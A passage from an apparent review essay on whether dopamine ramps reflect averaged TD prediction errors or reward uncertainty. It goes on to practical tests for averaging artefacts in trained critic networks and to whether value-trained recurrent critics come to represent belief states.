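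Thurnham and colleagues answer that outcomes before the last one also have to be considered. In their simulation, the negative errors shrank over a run of unrewarded trials, so activity rose towards baseline after a trial without reward. This holds for particular sequences, but their example shows errors at the time of the reward, not during the wait. In any case, older outcomes are random, so their effects average out over many trials and the difference in the formula remains.

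A better reply would start by estimating the learning rate in these neurons. This can be done from their responses to reward, because a rewarded trial raises the value estimate, so the next reward should produce a smaller response. Niv and colleagues cite a study by Nakahara and colleagues that used this method in a different task and estimated a learning rate of 0.3. Fiorillo and colleagues did not report such an estimate. If the rate were near zero, the missing difference would be expected, but the model could not explain the ramp.

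### A ramp that grows while the reward response doesn't

The other quantitative objection concerns the cues that each promised one of two amounts of liquid. The ramp grew with the gap between the amounts, which Fiorillo and colleagues show in 35 neurons not selected for any response to the task. In the averaging model, the larger ramp comes from larger errors at the time of the reward.

But those errors didn't grow. Across 57 neurons, including the same 35, the burst at the reward was the same for all three cues, and so was the response when the better outcome didn't come. The neurons seemed to adjust their sensitivity to the range of rewards the cue predicted. If the ramp is made of leftover reward errors, it should also have been the same for all three cues.

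Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, offers an explanation for the constant burst. In his model, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the value of each cue instead of a single estimate. The dopamine signal is the TD error divided by the variance that the learner expects in the upcoming reward:

scaled error = δ / λ

The learner also estimates how quickly each cue's meaning changes. Large errors raise that estimate, which raises λ (here the expected variance, not the eligibility trace). A cue that predicts more liquid therefore produces a larger error, but also a larger λ, by which the error is divided. In the simulation, the two increases nearly cancel, so rewards of very different sizes produce nearly the same response.

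If the brain divides the errors during the wait by the same factor, the ramp should be constant as well, and the objection to the averaging explanation holds. If it compresses only the large errors at the outcome, the small errors during the wait would keep their original scale and could still add up to a ramp that grows with the spread. Gershman's model may allow this second possibility, because the noise in the rewards sets a minimum for λ, which prevents the model from enlarging small errors. But he simulated the response to the reward, not the ramp.

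A second possible reply is that a wider spread raises the learning rate, as the Pearce–Hall theory would suggest. A larger share of the same reward error would then reach the earlier steps. But a higher learning rate would also increase dependence on the previous outcome, which the recordings don't show.

Both replies require the brain to estimate how variable the reward is, to set either the divisor or the learning rate, so uncertainty would still be represented somewhere.

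### Trace conditioning

In the main experiments, which used delay conditioning, the picture stayed on the screen until the reward was due. In trace conditioning, the cue ends earlier, leaving a gap before the reward. If the ramp represents uncertainty, it should be at least as large in trace conditioning, because the reward is just as unpredictable and the animal's uncertainty is increased by having to time the gap without help. But Niv and colleagues point out that the ramp was small or absent in a trace conditioning experiment by Morris and colleagues, and in a variant that Fiorillo's group had run themselves.

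In Morris and colleagues' recordings, the average activity at the time of the reward also stayed positive. The TD model produces that combination at a low learning rate, which is plausible because animals learn slowly when a gap separates the cue from the reward. Niv and colleagues also report, from a personal communication, that the learning rate in those data was very low.

This is good evidence against a simple uncertainty signal, but the idea can still be defended. If the signal directs attention to the cue, as Fiorillo's group suggested in 2003, it might need a cue that is still visible, though that would be a narrower claim than the group first made. Nakahara and colleagues' learning-rate estimate of 0.3 also came from trace conditioning, so the rate isn't always close to zero in such tasks. At 0.3, the model's ramp one step before the reward is still about 30% of its height at the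 reward. Niv and colleagues suggested looking for this ramp in trace-conditioning recordings.

The results are hard to reconcile with the TD model. The model explains the missing ramp in trace conditioning by a low learning rate, so it needs a high one to explain the ramp in delay conditioning. With a high learning rate, the previous outcome should make a difference, but in delay conditioning it made none.

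### Do errors travel backwards?

Fiorillo and colleagues' last objection is that TD learning doesn't require errors to move back through the wait step by step. That movement comes from the tapped delay line, and in other versions the response moves from the reward to the cue without appearing at the moments in between. They also found it odd that the brain would produce a long series of precisely timed errors that are supposed to cancel out.

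Niv and colleagues had acknowledged that other versions behave differently, but they took the ramp as the best evidence then available for the backward movement. In 2005 nobody had clearly seen that movement in dopamine neurons, and for years afterwards researchers looked for it without finding it.

Researchers have since observed this shift in mice. In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) gave mice an odour for one second, followed by a two-second delay and a drop of water. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, an area that receives much of it. Early in training, dopamine rose late in the wait. As the mice learned, the peak moved towards the odour by about 4 milliseconds per trial. The shift occurred in every mouse, and it occurred again, faster, when experienced mice learned that a familiar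 odour had a new meaning. Licking didn't explain the shift, because it peaked almost a second after dopamine and its timing didn't move consistently. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reports the same shift in both the activity of dopamine cells and the release of dopamine.

*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) found a related effect by measuring dopamine in rats as they looked for rewards in a changing maze. Value spread back step by step along the paths the rats had taken, as in TD learning, but the rats also inferred the values of other parts of the maze. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) recorded from many neurons and stimulated dopamine fibres with light to examine how the circuit might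 compute the error. Schultz, a co-author of the 2005 reply, now accepts that small errors travel backwards in some tasks. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024), he lists them among the slower dopamine signals, but also lists reward risk there.

The mechanism that Niv and colleagues needed exists, but this doesn't show that it caused the ramp in the monkeys. In their simulation, errors crossed two seconds in about 25 trials, or 80 milliseconds per trial, twenty times as fast as the 4 milliseconds per trial in the mice. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the mice's rate implies a learning rate of 0.04, and the average error one step before the reward would be less than a tenth of the average error at the reward. The comparison is rough, because the mice were learning from scratch and nobody knows how long a step in the brain is. But the monkeys were highly trained, and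 Amo and colleagues expect the gradual shift to weaken or disappear with overtraining, as animals learn to treat the whole wait as one state or to infer the value as soon as the cue appears.

Amo and colleagues used a slow sensor, which adds up small errors that are close together in time and makes a moving bump easier to see. Their signal also combines many nerve fibres, and they did not settle what single neurons do.

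The tapped delay line has become harder to defend as a model of the brain. Some neurons do fire in sequence between a cue and a reward, but *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* notes that these sequences generally appear after the animal has learned the association, and that they rearrange or stretch when the interval changes. Niv and colleagues' model has a fixed sequence from the start, so the 2005 reply was right to question it.

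### Prediction errors that ramp on every trial

The two groups had assumed that a ramp within a single trial would favour uncertainty, and that one appearing only when trials were averaged would favour TD errors. Later experiments weakened that assumption. In 2013, Howe and colleagues found that dopamine climbed steadily as rats ran through a maze towards a reward. Lloyd and Dayan reproduce a single trial in which the rat paused on the way, and the dopamine level closely followed the rat's distance from the goal.

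*The Role of State Uncertainty in the Dynamics of Dopamine* (Mikhael, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows how a prediction error can climb like this even after long training. An animal that isn't sure how far away the reward is has to average the values of all the positions where it might be. Because of discounting, value rises more and more steeply towards the reward. The nearer positions therefore raise the average by more than the farther ones lower it, so the estimate is too high. This excess grows with the animal's uncertainty about its position.

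Landmarks reduce that uncertainty as the animal moves. From a distance, its idea of the next position is vague, with a standard deviation l, and on arrival it is sharper, with a smaller standard deviation s. The next position therefore seems more valuable in advance than it does on arrival. If the animal learned from the inflated forecasts, all its values would end up too high. Mikhael and colleagues assume that it corrects for this, and show that the price of correct values is a positive error that never goes away:

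δ = (exp[(ln γ)²(l² − s²)/2] − 1) × V

For example, with γ = 0.9, l = 3 steps and s = 1 step, the error is about 4.5% of the value. For a reward of 1, the error grows from 0.016 ten steps before the reward to 0.041 one step before it. Without landmarks, l equals s and there is no ramp. This fits the general pattern in the experiments they review, where dopamine ramps when animals can see their progress towards a reward and stays flat during a plain wait after a cue.

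The experiment used 11 mice in a virtual corridor. On a quarter of the trials, the scene gradually darkened, which removed the landmarks as the mouse approached the reward. Under the model, dopamine should first rise and then fall on these trials, and its level was significantly higher in the middle of the trial than at either end. The mice licked more and more towards the end, so they still expected the reward, and a value signal should have kept rising with the licking. In earlier experiments by the same group, dopamine dropped to baseline when the corridor stopped moving and jumped when the mouse was suddenly closer to the goal. Those results also fit a prediction error better than a value.

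The correction is an assumption, and Mikhael and colleagues discuss other ways to get a ramping error, such as a learned value function with the wrong shape. But none of this explains the 2003 recordings. The picture on the screen didn't change during the wait, so it gave the monkeys no sign of progress. The error in the formula also grows with value, so it should have been largest when reward was certain, but the monkeys' neurons didn't ramp then.

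The model still matters for interpreting ramps, because its error is present on every trial and depends on uncertainty even when value is fixed. But the model multiplies value by a term for how much uncertainty the next landmark removes, so a brain area that received only this error signal couldn't distinguish a valuable position from an informative one.

Lloyd and Dayan offer three further accounts, which don't exclude each other. One also relies on uncertainty, but about the animal's own behaviour. When a rat can press a lever whenever it likes, the critic can't predict exactly when the actor will press. Just before the press, that uncertainty disappears and the reward is suddenly close, which produces a positive prediction error. In an experiment by Roitman and colleagues, dopamine did begin to rise shortly before the press. On trials where the rat waited more than five seconds, the peak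 at the press was about twice as high as the peak at the cue.

In their second account, averaging again produces the ramp, but without unequal coding of errors. If dopamine speeds up decisions and its level fluctuates at random, the animal will tend to decide when the level is high. When trials are aligned to the moment of decision, the average will then rise towards that moment, even though the level in each trial only fluctuated. In the third account, the long ramps in mazes reflect a slow signal, similar to an average rate of reward, that controls how vigorously the animal acts.

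Dopamine release also doesn't always follow dopamine firing. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* found ramps in firing during navigation. But according to *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation*, release in rats can also ramp up while the recorded dopamine cells fire no faster, apparently because other neurons in the receiving area promote it. A ramp in release is therefore not necessarily evidence about the spikes that Fiorillo's group counted.

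### The test that is still missing

The evidence that dopamine bursts signal prediction errors has become stronger since 2005, and beliefs about hidden states can shape those errors. For example, *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* found that models that update such beliefs matched dopamine release in mice better than models that don't. In that case, state uncertainty affects the signal by changing the prediction, so a separate uncertainty signal isn't needed.

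It is much less clear which explanation fits the original ramp. The previous-outcome test is a serious problem for the averaging explanation in the form that Niv and colleagues simulated, but trace conditioning is also a problem for the idea that the ramp codes uncertainty. It is also uncertain how general the ramp is. *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* found that lowering the chance of a food pellet from 1 to 0.5 didn't increase sustained dopamine release during the cue in any of the three groups tested. Release isn't the same as firing, and those animals weren't Fiorillo's monkeys, but a general signal of reward uncertainty should have appeared there.

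Niv and colleagues described the experiment that would separate the two accounts most directly. An experimenter would record many dopamine neurons at once and average across neurons within one trial, instead of across trials, to see whether the activity climbs smoothly or jumps up and down. The neurons should have similar learning rates, or their prediction errors would arrive at different times and blur together. An experimenter recording one neuron at a time could instead use the model to compute the expected errors from the preceding outcomes, and check whether they predict the firing better than a steady ramp does.

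Nobody appears to have published this experiment for the 2003 task. Sensors like the one Amo and colleagues used already combine signals from many nerve fibres within a single trial, and their mice also learned that one odour was followed by water on 40% of trials. Continuing such recordings after learning, and sorting the trials by the outcomes of previous ones, would come close to the missing test, although a slow sensor might blur a series of separate errors into an apparent ramp.

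## How can an averaging artefact be detected in a trained network?

In a trained network, unlike in a brain, an experimenter can read every unit at every step of a single episode without firing noise or sensor lag, feed in exactly the same inputs twice, and turn off learning. Most of the measurements that the dopamine researchers lacked are therefore fairly easy to make.

A unit inside a critic, or the critic's TD error, may climb on average while an uncertain reward is pending. Each test below removes one way averaging could have produced that ramp. If the ramp remains after all of them, it occurs in single episodes, but that is only one of the three requirements for an explicit representation of uncertainty. The most common cause of such a ramp in a critic is discounting, which is unrelated to uncertainty.

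### Freeze the weights

The ramp that Niv and colleagues described depends on learning. If the weights stop changing, the errors stop moving back towards the cue, and every episode with the same cue has the same errors during the wait. A ramp that comes from averaging errors that vary from trial to trial must then disappear.

The frozen errors needn't be zero, though. In the earlier six-trial example, freezing the critic after the second trial leaves values of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.18. Every later episode then has an error of +0.32 at step 2 and −0.64 at step 3. Freezing one trial later gives −0.45 and −0.27 instead. An experimenter could happen to freeze the critic when the frozen errors rise towards the reward, and the rise would look convincing because it would recur in every episode.

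To detect an averaging artefact, researchers can repeat the test on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training, and look at each one separately. Leftover errors change size and sign from one checkpoint to the next, while a signal the network computes from its inputs should keep roughly the same shape once training has settled.

Averaging the checkpoints would bring the artefact back. Each checkpoint reflects different recent outcomes, so averaging checkpoints is like averaging trials. If the errors are coded unequally, the average shows the same ramp as before. Averaging over random seeds has the same effect. A seed is the number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training episodes, so networks with different seeds reflect different recent outcomes. This mistake is easy to make because researchers average over seeds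 to make their results more reliable.

Freezing removes only the climb. The outcome still varies, so unequal coding still produces a positive average at the time of the reward.

The artefact is probably small in most modern critics because they learn from many episodes at once. If each update averages the outcomes of 100 episodes with the same cue, the standard deviation of that average is 0.05 at p = 0.5, compared with 0.5 for a single outcome. At the same learning rate, the leftover errors and the ramp they produce are about a tenth as large. A large ramp in a critic trained this way probably has another cause.

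Even when the weights are fixed, past outcomes can affect a later episode in two ways. Many training programs rescale inputs or rewards with running averages, which keep changing unless the experimenter freezes them too. A recurrent critic can also carry activity over from the previous episode unless the experimenter resets its memory. If the experimenter prevents both, a ramp that remains at every checkpoint can't be made of errors moving between trials. If the ramp disappears, it depended on learning and wasn't a signal computed from the current episode.

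### Average before the rectifier

Niv and colleagues' ramp also depends on unequal coding of positive and negative errors. In an artificial network, this inequality usually comes from a rectifier, either a leaky one or a plain one that outputs zero for every negative input. Neurophysiologists could count only the output spikes, but an experimenter working with a network can also record the rectifier's signed input, and can average the input and the output over the same episodes.

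An input that is +0.4 in half the episodes and −0.4 in the other half averages zero, but the output of a plain rectifier averages 0.2. A ramp that appears in the output but not in the signed input comes from rectification. If the signed input also ramps, rectification isn't the cause, but a critic that hasn't fully converged might be. The critic frozen at V(3) = 0.18 has an average signed error of 0.32 at the time of the reward only because its estimate is too low. Other checkpoints would show errors in the opposite direction.

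Experimenters can also introduce the rectification when they log training. Logs often record the absolute or squared TD error to show how well the critic is learning. For a binary reward, the average absolute error of a well-trained critic is twice the reward's variance, so a plot of it will look like an uncertainty signal even though nothing in the network represents uncertainty.

A positive average after rectification is more than an artefact in one case. Suppose a later layer adds up 100 rectifying units, and in each episode half of them receive +0.4 and half receive −0.4. Their sum is 20 in every episode. The network itself has done the averaging within the episode, so later computation could use the result. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the test on the summed signal, and can't dismiss that signal on the grounds that the input to each rectifying unit averages zero.

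### Regress on past outcomes

Niv and colleagues proposed comparing the errors expected from past outcomes with a steady ramp. Nobody knew how large the effect of past outcomes should be in the monkeys' neurons, but in a simple artificial critic, the experimenter knows the learning rate, which determines the whole pattern. The critic has to keep learning during the test, because freezing it removes the effect of past outcomes.

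In the four-step task, the error one step before the reward is V(3) − V(2). V(3) is a weighted average of past outcomes that favours recent ones, and V(2) is the same kind of average of earlier values of V(3). Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of each past reward on the present error:

| Learning rate | Last trial | Two trials ago | Three trials ago | Four trials ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
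| 0.8 | +0.80 | −0.48 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.05 |

At a learning rate of 0.8, a reward on the last trial raises the error and a reward on any earlier trial lowers it. Over a long enough history, these effects sum to zero at every learning rate. This pattern is distinctive, so a regression that recovers it is good evidence that the activity consists of travelling errors.

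An ordinary linear regression can still mislead if the activity comes from a rectifier. Past outcomes explain why one trial differs from another, but they don't explain the average over all trials. At a learning rate of 0.8, that average is 0.17 one step before the reward. A regression with a separate ramp term would attribute all of it to the ramp, although in this case it is entirely an artefact. The experimenter should therefore pass the predicted errors through the same rectifier, then compare the two models on episodes not used to fit them.

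A deep network has no single learning rate, because one update changes many values at once, but exact replay can still measure the effect of one outcome. The experimenter saves the network just before a training episode and trains two copies on that episode, one with the reward and one without. Both copies then run through the same next episode, and any difference between their values comes from that outcome. In the simple critic with a learning rate of 0.8, the values should differ by exactly 0.8 one step before the reward. If the values in two copies of a network both ramp and hardly differ, the last outcome isn't the source of the ramp. Repeating the procedure with a whole batch, or with outcomes further back, tests for slower effects.

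### Compare steps with ramps

An average can also rise smoothly without learning or rectification, for example when a unit switches on once per episode at a time that varies between episodes.

Neuroscientists have argued about this possibility in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the monkey's parietal cortex. The average activity of many LIP neurons ramps while a monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the usual account, called drift-diffusion, the neurons add up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound, so each trial combines a steady drift with random wandering.

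Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the spikes of 40 such neurons. In the ramp model, the firing rate drifted noisily from a fixed starting time until it reached an upper bound. In the step model, it jumped once, up or down, at a random time. The step model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. When the researchers lined up the trials at the inferred steps, the smooth average became a sharp jump. They acknowledged that this didn't rule out ramps. Lining up noisy data at the best-fitting jump will make almost any average look sharper. The variance across trials was better evidence, because the step model explained 40% of it, while the ramp model did worse than a constant would have done.

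Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the step could happen at any time but the ramp had to start at a fixed time. They argued that the monkey probably used only 70 to 310 milliseconds of evidence from trials that lasted 500 to 1,000, so the ramp's start could easily have varied. They also cited an experiment that presented the evidence as a series of shapes. LIP neurons gave a graded response to each shape, and later shapes had as much effect as earlier ones, which wouldn't happen if many neurons had already made their only step. In their *Response to Comment* (2016), Latimer and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the stepping model was a better statistical description of the spikes, and that results from other tasks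 weren't relevant to that claim.

A more damaging criticism was that the ramp model let a rising rate level off at the upper bound, but a falling rate could only continue towards zero. Real LIP neurons often level off at about 10 spikes per second. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, simulated neurons that followed the ramp model exactly, and Latimer's software classified all but one of the data sets correctly. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates, the software strongly favoured steps. The recordings showed the same bias. Of the 31 neurons whose lower rate was above 2 spikes per second, only 4 were classified as ramps, compared with 5 of the 9 neurons below that level.

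In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), Zoltowski and colleagues gave the ramp model a non-zero baseline and a more flexible output. It then accounted for about as many neurons as the step model. Many of the fitted ramps wandered so much that they were hard to distinguish from steps.

Recording many neurons at once helped more than improving the models. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined their activity into one signal for each decision. The signals wandered, spread apart over time and had correlations close to those of a random walk, as drift-diffusion predicts. One weighting of the neurons was designed to produce ramps, which might have biased the result, but a plain average of the neurons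 that responded to one of the choice targets looked much the same. This is strong evidence that the combined signal changes gradually, but weaker evidence that single neurons do, because neurons that step at different moments can also add up to a gradual signal, as Latimer and colleagues had noted in 2015.

Jumps and ramps are hard to tell apart in neural recordings mainly because researchers have to infer a firing rate from scattered spikes. In a network, they can read the activity directly. A simple measure is the largest change between two neighbouring time steps as a share of the total rise, which is 1 for a clean jump and 0.05 for a straight ramp over 20 steps. The variance across episodes also helps. It is zero if the ramps are identical. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1 and a fraction f of the episodes have switched so far, the variance is f(1 − f), which peaks when half have switched.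 The variance of an unbounded random walk keeps growing.

The lesson from Zylberberg and Shadlen still applies when software sorts thousands of units. The software should first sort artificial traces whose true shape is known, including ramps with baselines, variable starting times and curves. If it classifies those ramps as steps, its results for the network are unreliable. If it classifies them correctly and finds jumps in most of the network's episodes, the smooth ramp in the average is an artefact, although the jumps may still carry information about uncertainty. If single episodes climb gradually, averaging didn't create the climb, but its cause is still unknown.

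### Line up episodes of different length

Episodes often end at different times, and the later part of an average then includes only the episodes that lasted, an effect called selective survival. In Steinemann and colleagues' averages, this helps to flatten the climb near the end, because trials that are about to finish drop out.

It can also create a ramp from nothing. Suppose that episodes last between 1 and 10 steps, all lengths equally common, and that a unit stays constant throughout each episode at a tenth of its length. The unit is at 0.3 in every step of a three-step episode and at 1 in every step of a ten-step episode. Averaged over the episodes still running at step t, its activity is

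(t + 10)/20

which rises in a perfectly straight line from 0.55 at step 1 to 1 at step 10. Lining up the same episodes at their ends reverses the slope, so that the average falls from 1 to 0.55. A critic could easily have a unit like this if, for example, it responds to features of a game level that also make the level take longer.

Changing the alignment is therefore a quick check, and Shadlen and colleagues used it against the step model. If LIP neurons stepped when the decision ended, averages aligned to that moment should show a flat wait and then an abrupt jump, but they don't. A more direct check is to compute the change from one step to the next within each episode and average those changes across episodes. In the example, every change is zero. If the average changes are positive throughout the wait, selective survival did not produce the ramp. Restricting the analysis to episodes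 that last for the whole wait also works, though long episodes may not be typical. Any zeros that the software added to pad short episodes have to be removed first.

### Separate mixtures before averaging

Averages can also misrepresent how much uncertainty there is. Suppose that a cue leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in half of the episodes and with probability 0.1 in the other half, and that a second cue shows which kind of episode it is. The critic's value is 0.9 or 0.1 and never anything in between. The average value is 0.5, which suggests a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the variance within each episode is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the rest is the spread between the two kinds:

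total variance = average variance within episodes + variance between their values

0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16

The 0.16 is the square of 0.4, the distance of each value from 0.5. It describes the set of episodes the experimenter collected and corresponds to nothing within a single episode. If the second cue were missing, the critic couldn't tell the two kinds of episode apart, its value would always be 0.5, and the full 0.25 would apply to every episode. The average value is the same with or without the second cue, but a histogram of single-episode values has two peaks with the cue and one without it.

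If the second cue comes at a random time during the wait, the variance of the expected reward drops from 0.25 to 0.09 in a single step. A unit that tracked this variance perfectly would drop abruptly in every episode, but its average across episodes would slope down smoothly. Although the slope would be an artefact of averaging, the unit would still represent uncertainty, so a step in single episodes is not evidence against such a representation.

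The same arithmetic applies to networks trained from different seeds. If half of them give a cue a value of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the variance of 0.16 measures disagreement between networks. Someone who has all the networks can use it as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but no single network contains it. Similarly, an average probe accuracy of 0.75 over ten networks could mean that the probe works moderately well in all of them, or that it is perfect in five and at chance (0.5) in the others.

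Averaging across examples can make two mechanisms in a language model look like one. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of a network's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. The usual methods score every connection on each example, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) applied one of these methods to an even mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object was in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is the baseline with the circuit removed. A circuit found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found from the boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. These low scores show that the average had merged two mechanisms, which the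 mixed circuit's high scores did not reveal.

Mixtures also turned up within single tasks. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as the same question in different wording. In only 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, which may mean only that one mechanism includes the other. As a remedy, they group examples with similar scores before averaging.

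Grouping inputs can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy sequences of common or rare words and word pieces. The circuits for common and rare items looked different, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same kind of input found different circuits. The tests did detect a real difference in small networks that the team had trained to use two separate rules.

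Neither study examined critics or averages over seeds, but both problems can arise in either case. An experimenter who finds two groups of episodes or seeds should analyse them separately and check whether the difference matters. For example, if two groups of episodes within one network use different codes, a probe trained on one group should fail on the other. If the probe works equally well on both, the groups may be only an artefact of the method used to find them.

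### Discounting makes a real ramp

None of these tests excludes discounting. If a reward of 1 comes with probability p after n more discounted steps, its value now is

V = γⁿ × p

With γ = 0.99 and a wait of 100 steps, discounting makes the value estimated by a perfectly trained critic rise gradually from 0.37p to p. This ramp appears in every episode and every alignment, with frozen weights, before any rectifier, and regardless of what happened on earlier trials. Every test for an averaging artefact will therefore correctly come out negative.

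The size of the ramp at different reward probabilities reveals the artefact. Over the whole wait, the value rises by p(1 − γⁿ), which is about 0.32 at p = 0.5 and 0.63 at p = 1, but a signal of outcome uncertainty should be absent at p = 1 because the reward is certain. An experiment that uses only probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would miss the difference, because value and variance both increase over that range.

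Leaving the discount factor out of the TD error can also produce a false ramp. In a well-trained critic, the error during the wait is γV(t) − V(t−1), which is zero. Niv and colleagues' formula has no discount, so applying it to a discounted critic gives an error of (1 − γ)V(t). With γ = 0.9 and successive values of 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, the error rises from 0.045 to 0.05, when it should be zero at both steps.

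Uncertain timing makes the problem worse, because value can then rise while uncertainty falls. Suppose a reward is guaranteed but could come at any of the next ten steps with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.65 at the start and reaches 1 if only the last step is left, when no uncertainty remains. Someone who saw only the rising activity might conclude that uncertainty was increasing.

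Training another critic with γ = 1 removes the ramp when the reward time is fixed, but the new network may differ from the old one in other ways. A matched-mean test avoids retraining by comparing a sure reward of 0.5 with an even chance of 0 or 1, both due at the same time. The two conditions have the same discounted value at every step of the wait. If the critic has learned equal values for both, subtracting the activity in one condition from that in the other removes the discount ramp, and any climb that remains needs another explanation.

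## Does a critic trained only to predict value come to encode uncertainty?

A critic with memory may learn to track uncertainty even though TD learning trains it to predict only the mean return. It has to predict value again at the next step, and the right prediction then can depend on how uncertain the situation is now.

### When equal values need different states

A recurrent critic computes its internal state z from its previous state and the latest observation o, then reads its value estimate from the new state with a set of weights w:

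z(t) = f(z(t−1), o(t))

V(t) = w · z(t)

The network's state, z, contains everything it retains about the past. If two histories lead to the same state and the same observation follows both, the next states will be identical, and so will the next value estimates. So if the correct values differ after that observation, an accurate critic must have been in different states before it, even if the two histories had the same value at that point.

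Uncertainty about a reward rate creates this situation. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with an unknown probability p on each play, and the critic predicts the next payment. Statisticians often describe beliefs about p with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Beta(1,1) treats every value of p as equally likely. After 49 successes and 49 failures, it becomes Beta(50,50), which is concentrated near 0.5.

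| Belief | Value now | Variance of the belief | Value after a success | Value after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.505 | 0.495 |

The variance of the belief determines how far the value moves. A success makes each possible p more plausible in proportion to p itself, so the new mean is E[p²]/E[p]. Since E[p²] is the variance plus the squared mean, this gives

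value after a success = V + Var(p)/V

for any belief about a fixed rate, not only a Beta distribution. At V = 0.5, the increase is twice the variance. A critic that predicts accurately after the next success must therefore have different internal states for beliefs with equal means and different variances. It doesn't need a unit that signals the variance, because the numbers of successes and failures contain the same information.

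This uncertainty about the machine is epistemic, since more plays reduce it. If every training episode has a new machine, p is also a hidden state of the task, so uncertainty about p is also state uncertainty. The argument doesn't extend to uncertainty about the network's own weights, because predicting value doesn't require a badly trained critic to represent that it is badly trained.

The argument also doesn't apply to outcome uncertainty when a cue fully determines the odds, as in the dopamine experiments. Suppose one picture is always followed by a reward of 0.5, and another by a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome of a trial doesn't change what either picture predicts on later trials. A fully trained critic can therefore use the same state for both while waiting for the outcome, though it may still keep them separate because the pictures look different.

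Even where the argument applies, the pressure to learn the distinction can be weak. Suppose the two histories in the table are equally common and a critic treats them as the same. Its best prediction after a success is 0.586, which is wrong by 0.081 for each history. That adds 0.0065 to an unavoidable squared error of about 0.24, an increase of less than 3%. A small network, or one trained briefly, may never learn the difference.

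### Critics that learned value from hidden states

One way to predict value in a task with hidden states is to compute the belief state first and then learn a value for it. Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each hidden state i:

new b(i) ∝ P(observation | i) × Σ P(i | j) × old b(j)

The sum over all previous states j is the probability of having moved into state i. The other factor measures how well i explains the latest observation. In tasks without actions, the correct value is a weighted sum of these beliefs.

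Computing beliefs this way requires knowing the task's probabilities. Hennig and colleagues asked whether a critic could predict value without that knowledge, and whether its activity would still come to resemble beliefs. They used two versions of the odour task, one in which the reward always came (Task 1) and the one described earlier, in which no reward came on one trial in ten (Task 2). The simulation divided time into 200-millisecond steps and had 25 hidden states, 14 for the time since the odour and 11 for the gap between trials.

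Each critic was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which learns how much of its previous state to keep at each step. It had 50 units and received only the odour and the reward as inputs. The researchers trained 12 critics on each task by TD learning, starting from different random weights. After training, the critics' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that computed exact beliefs. They also matched a pattern found in mice. Later rewards produced smaller errors in Task 1, where the reward was certain to come and so became more expected as time passed, and larger errors in Task 2, where a long wait suggested that there would be no reward.

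Hennig and colleagues compared the critics' activity with beliefs by fitting a linear readout that predicted all 25 beliefs from the 50 units. On new trials, it explained 0.61 of the variance of the beliefs in Task 1 and 0.67 in Task 2, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 for the same networks before training. The networks were trained only on a one-dimensional target, so the objective did not directly require this improvement. A second readout, which predicted the true hidden state, also improved with training and came close to the best performance possible with exact beliefs.

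Without input, a critic's activity usually settled at a resting point that corresponded to waiting for the next odour. An odour should affect the beliefs for at least 14 steps, until the last possible reward time, and a reward should affect them for about 10, the minimum gap between trials. In every trained network, activity took longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward. It also took longer after an odour in every Task 1 network than in any Task 2 network, which makes sense because only Task 2 included trials where the reward never came.

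But the critics could have predicted value without resembling beliefs this closely. When Hennig and colleagues varied network size from 2 to 100 units, two units were enough to predict value accurately in Task 2, but beliefs could be decoded much less accurately from the smaller networks' activity. So accurate value prediction alone is not evidence that a critic represents the full belief state.

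### Untrained networks as a baseline

Hennig and colleagues kept a network's recurrent weights at their random initial values and trained only the value readout. When the initial weights were suitably scaled, these networks predicted value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear readout could also recover beliefs and hidden states from their activity.

This works because a random network's response to an input fades differently in each unit, so the time since the input can be read from the pattern of activity across units. In Tasks 1 and 2, the correct belief depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a reward and how long ago it occurred. A fitted readout can therefore recover the correct belief from the network's activity, even though the recurrent network has learned nothing about the task.

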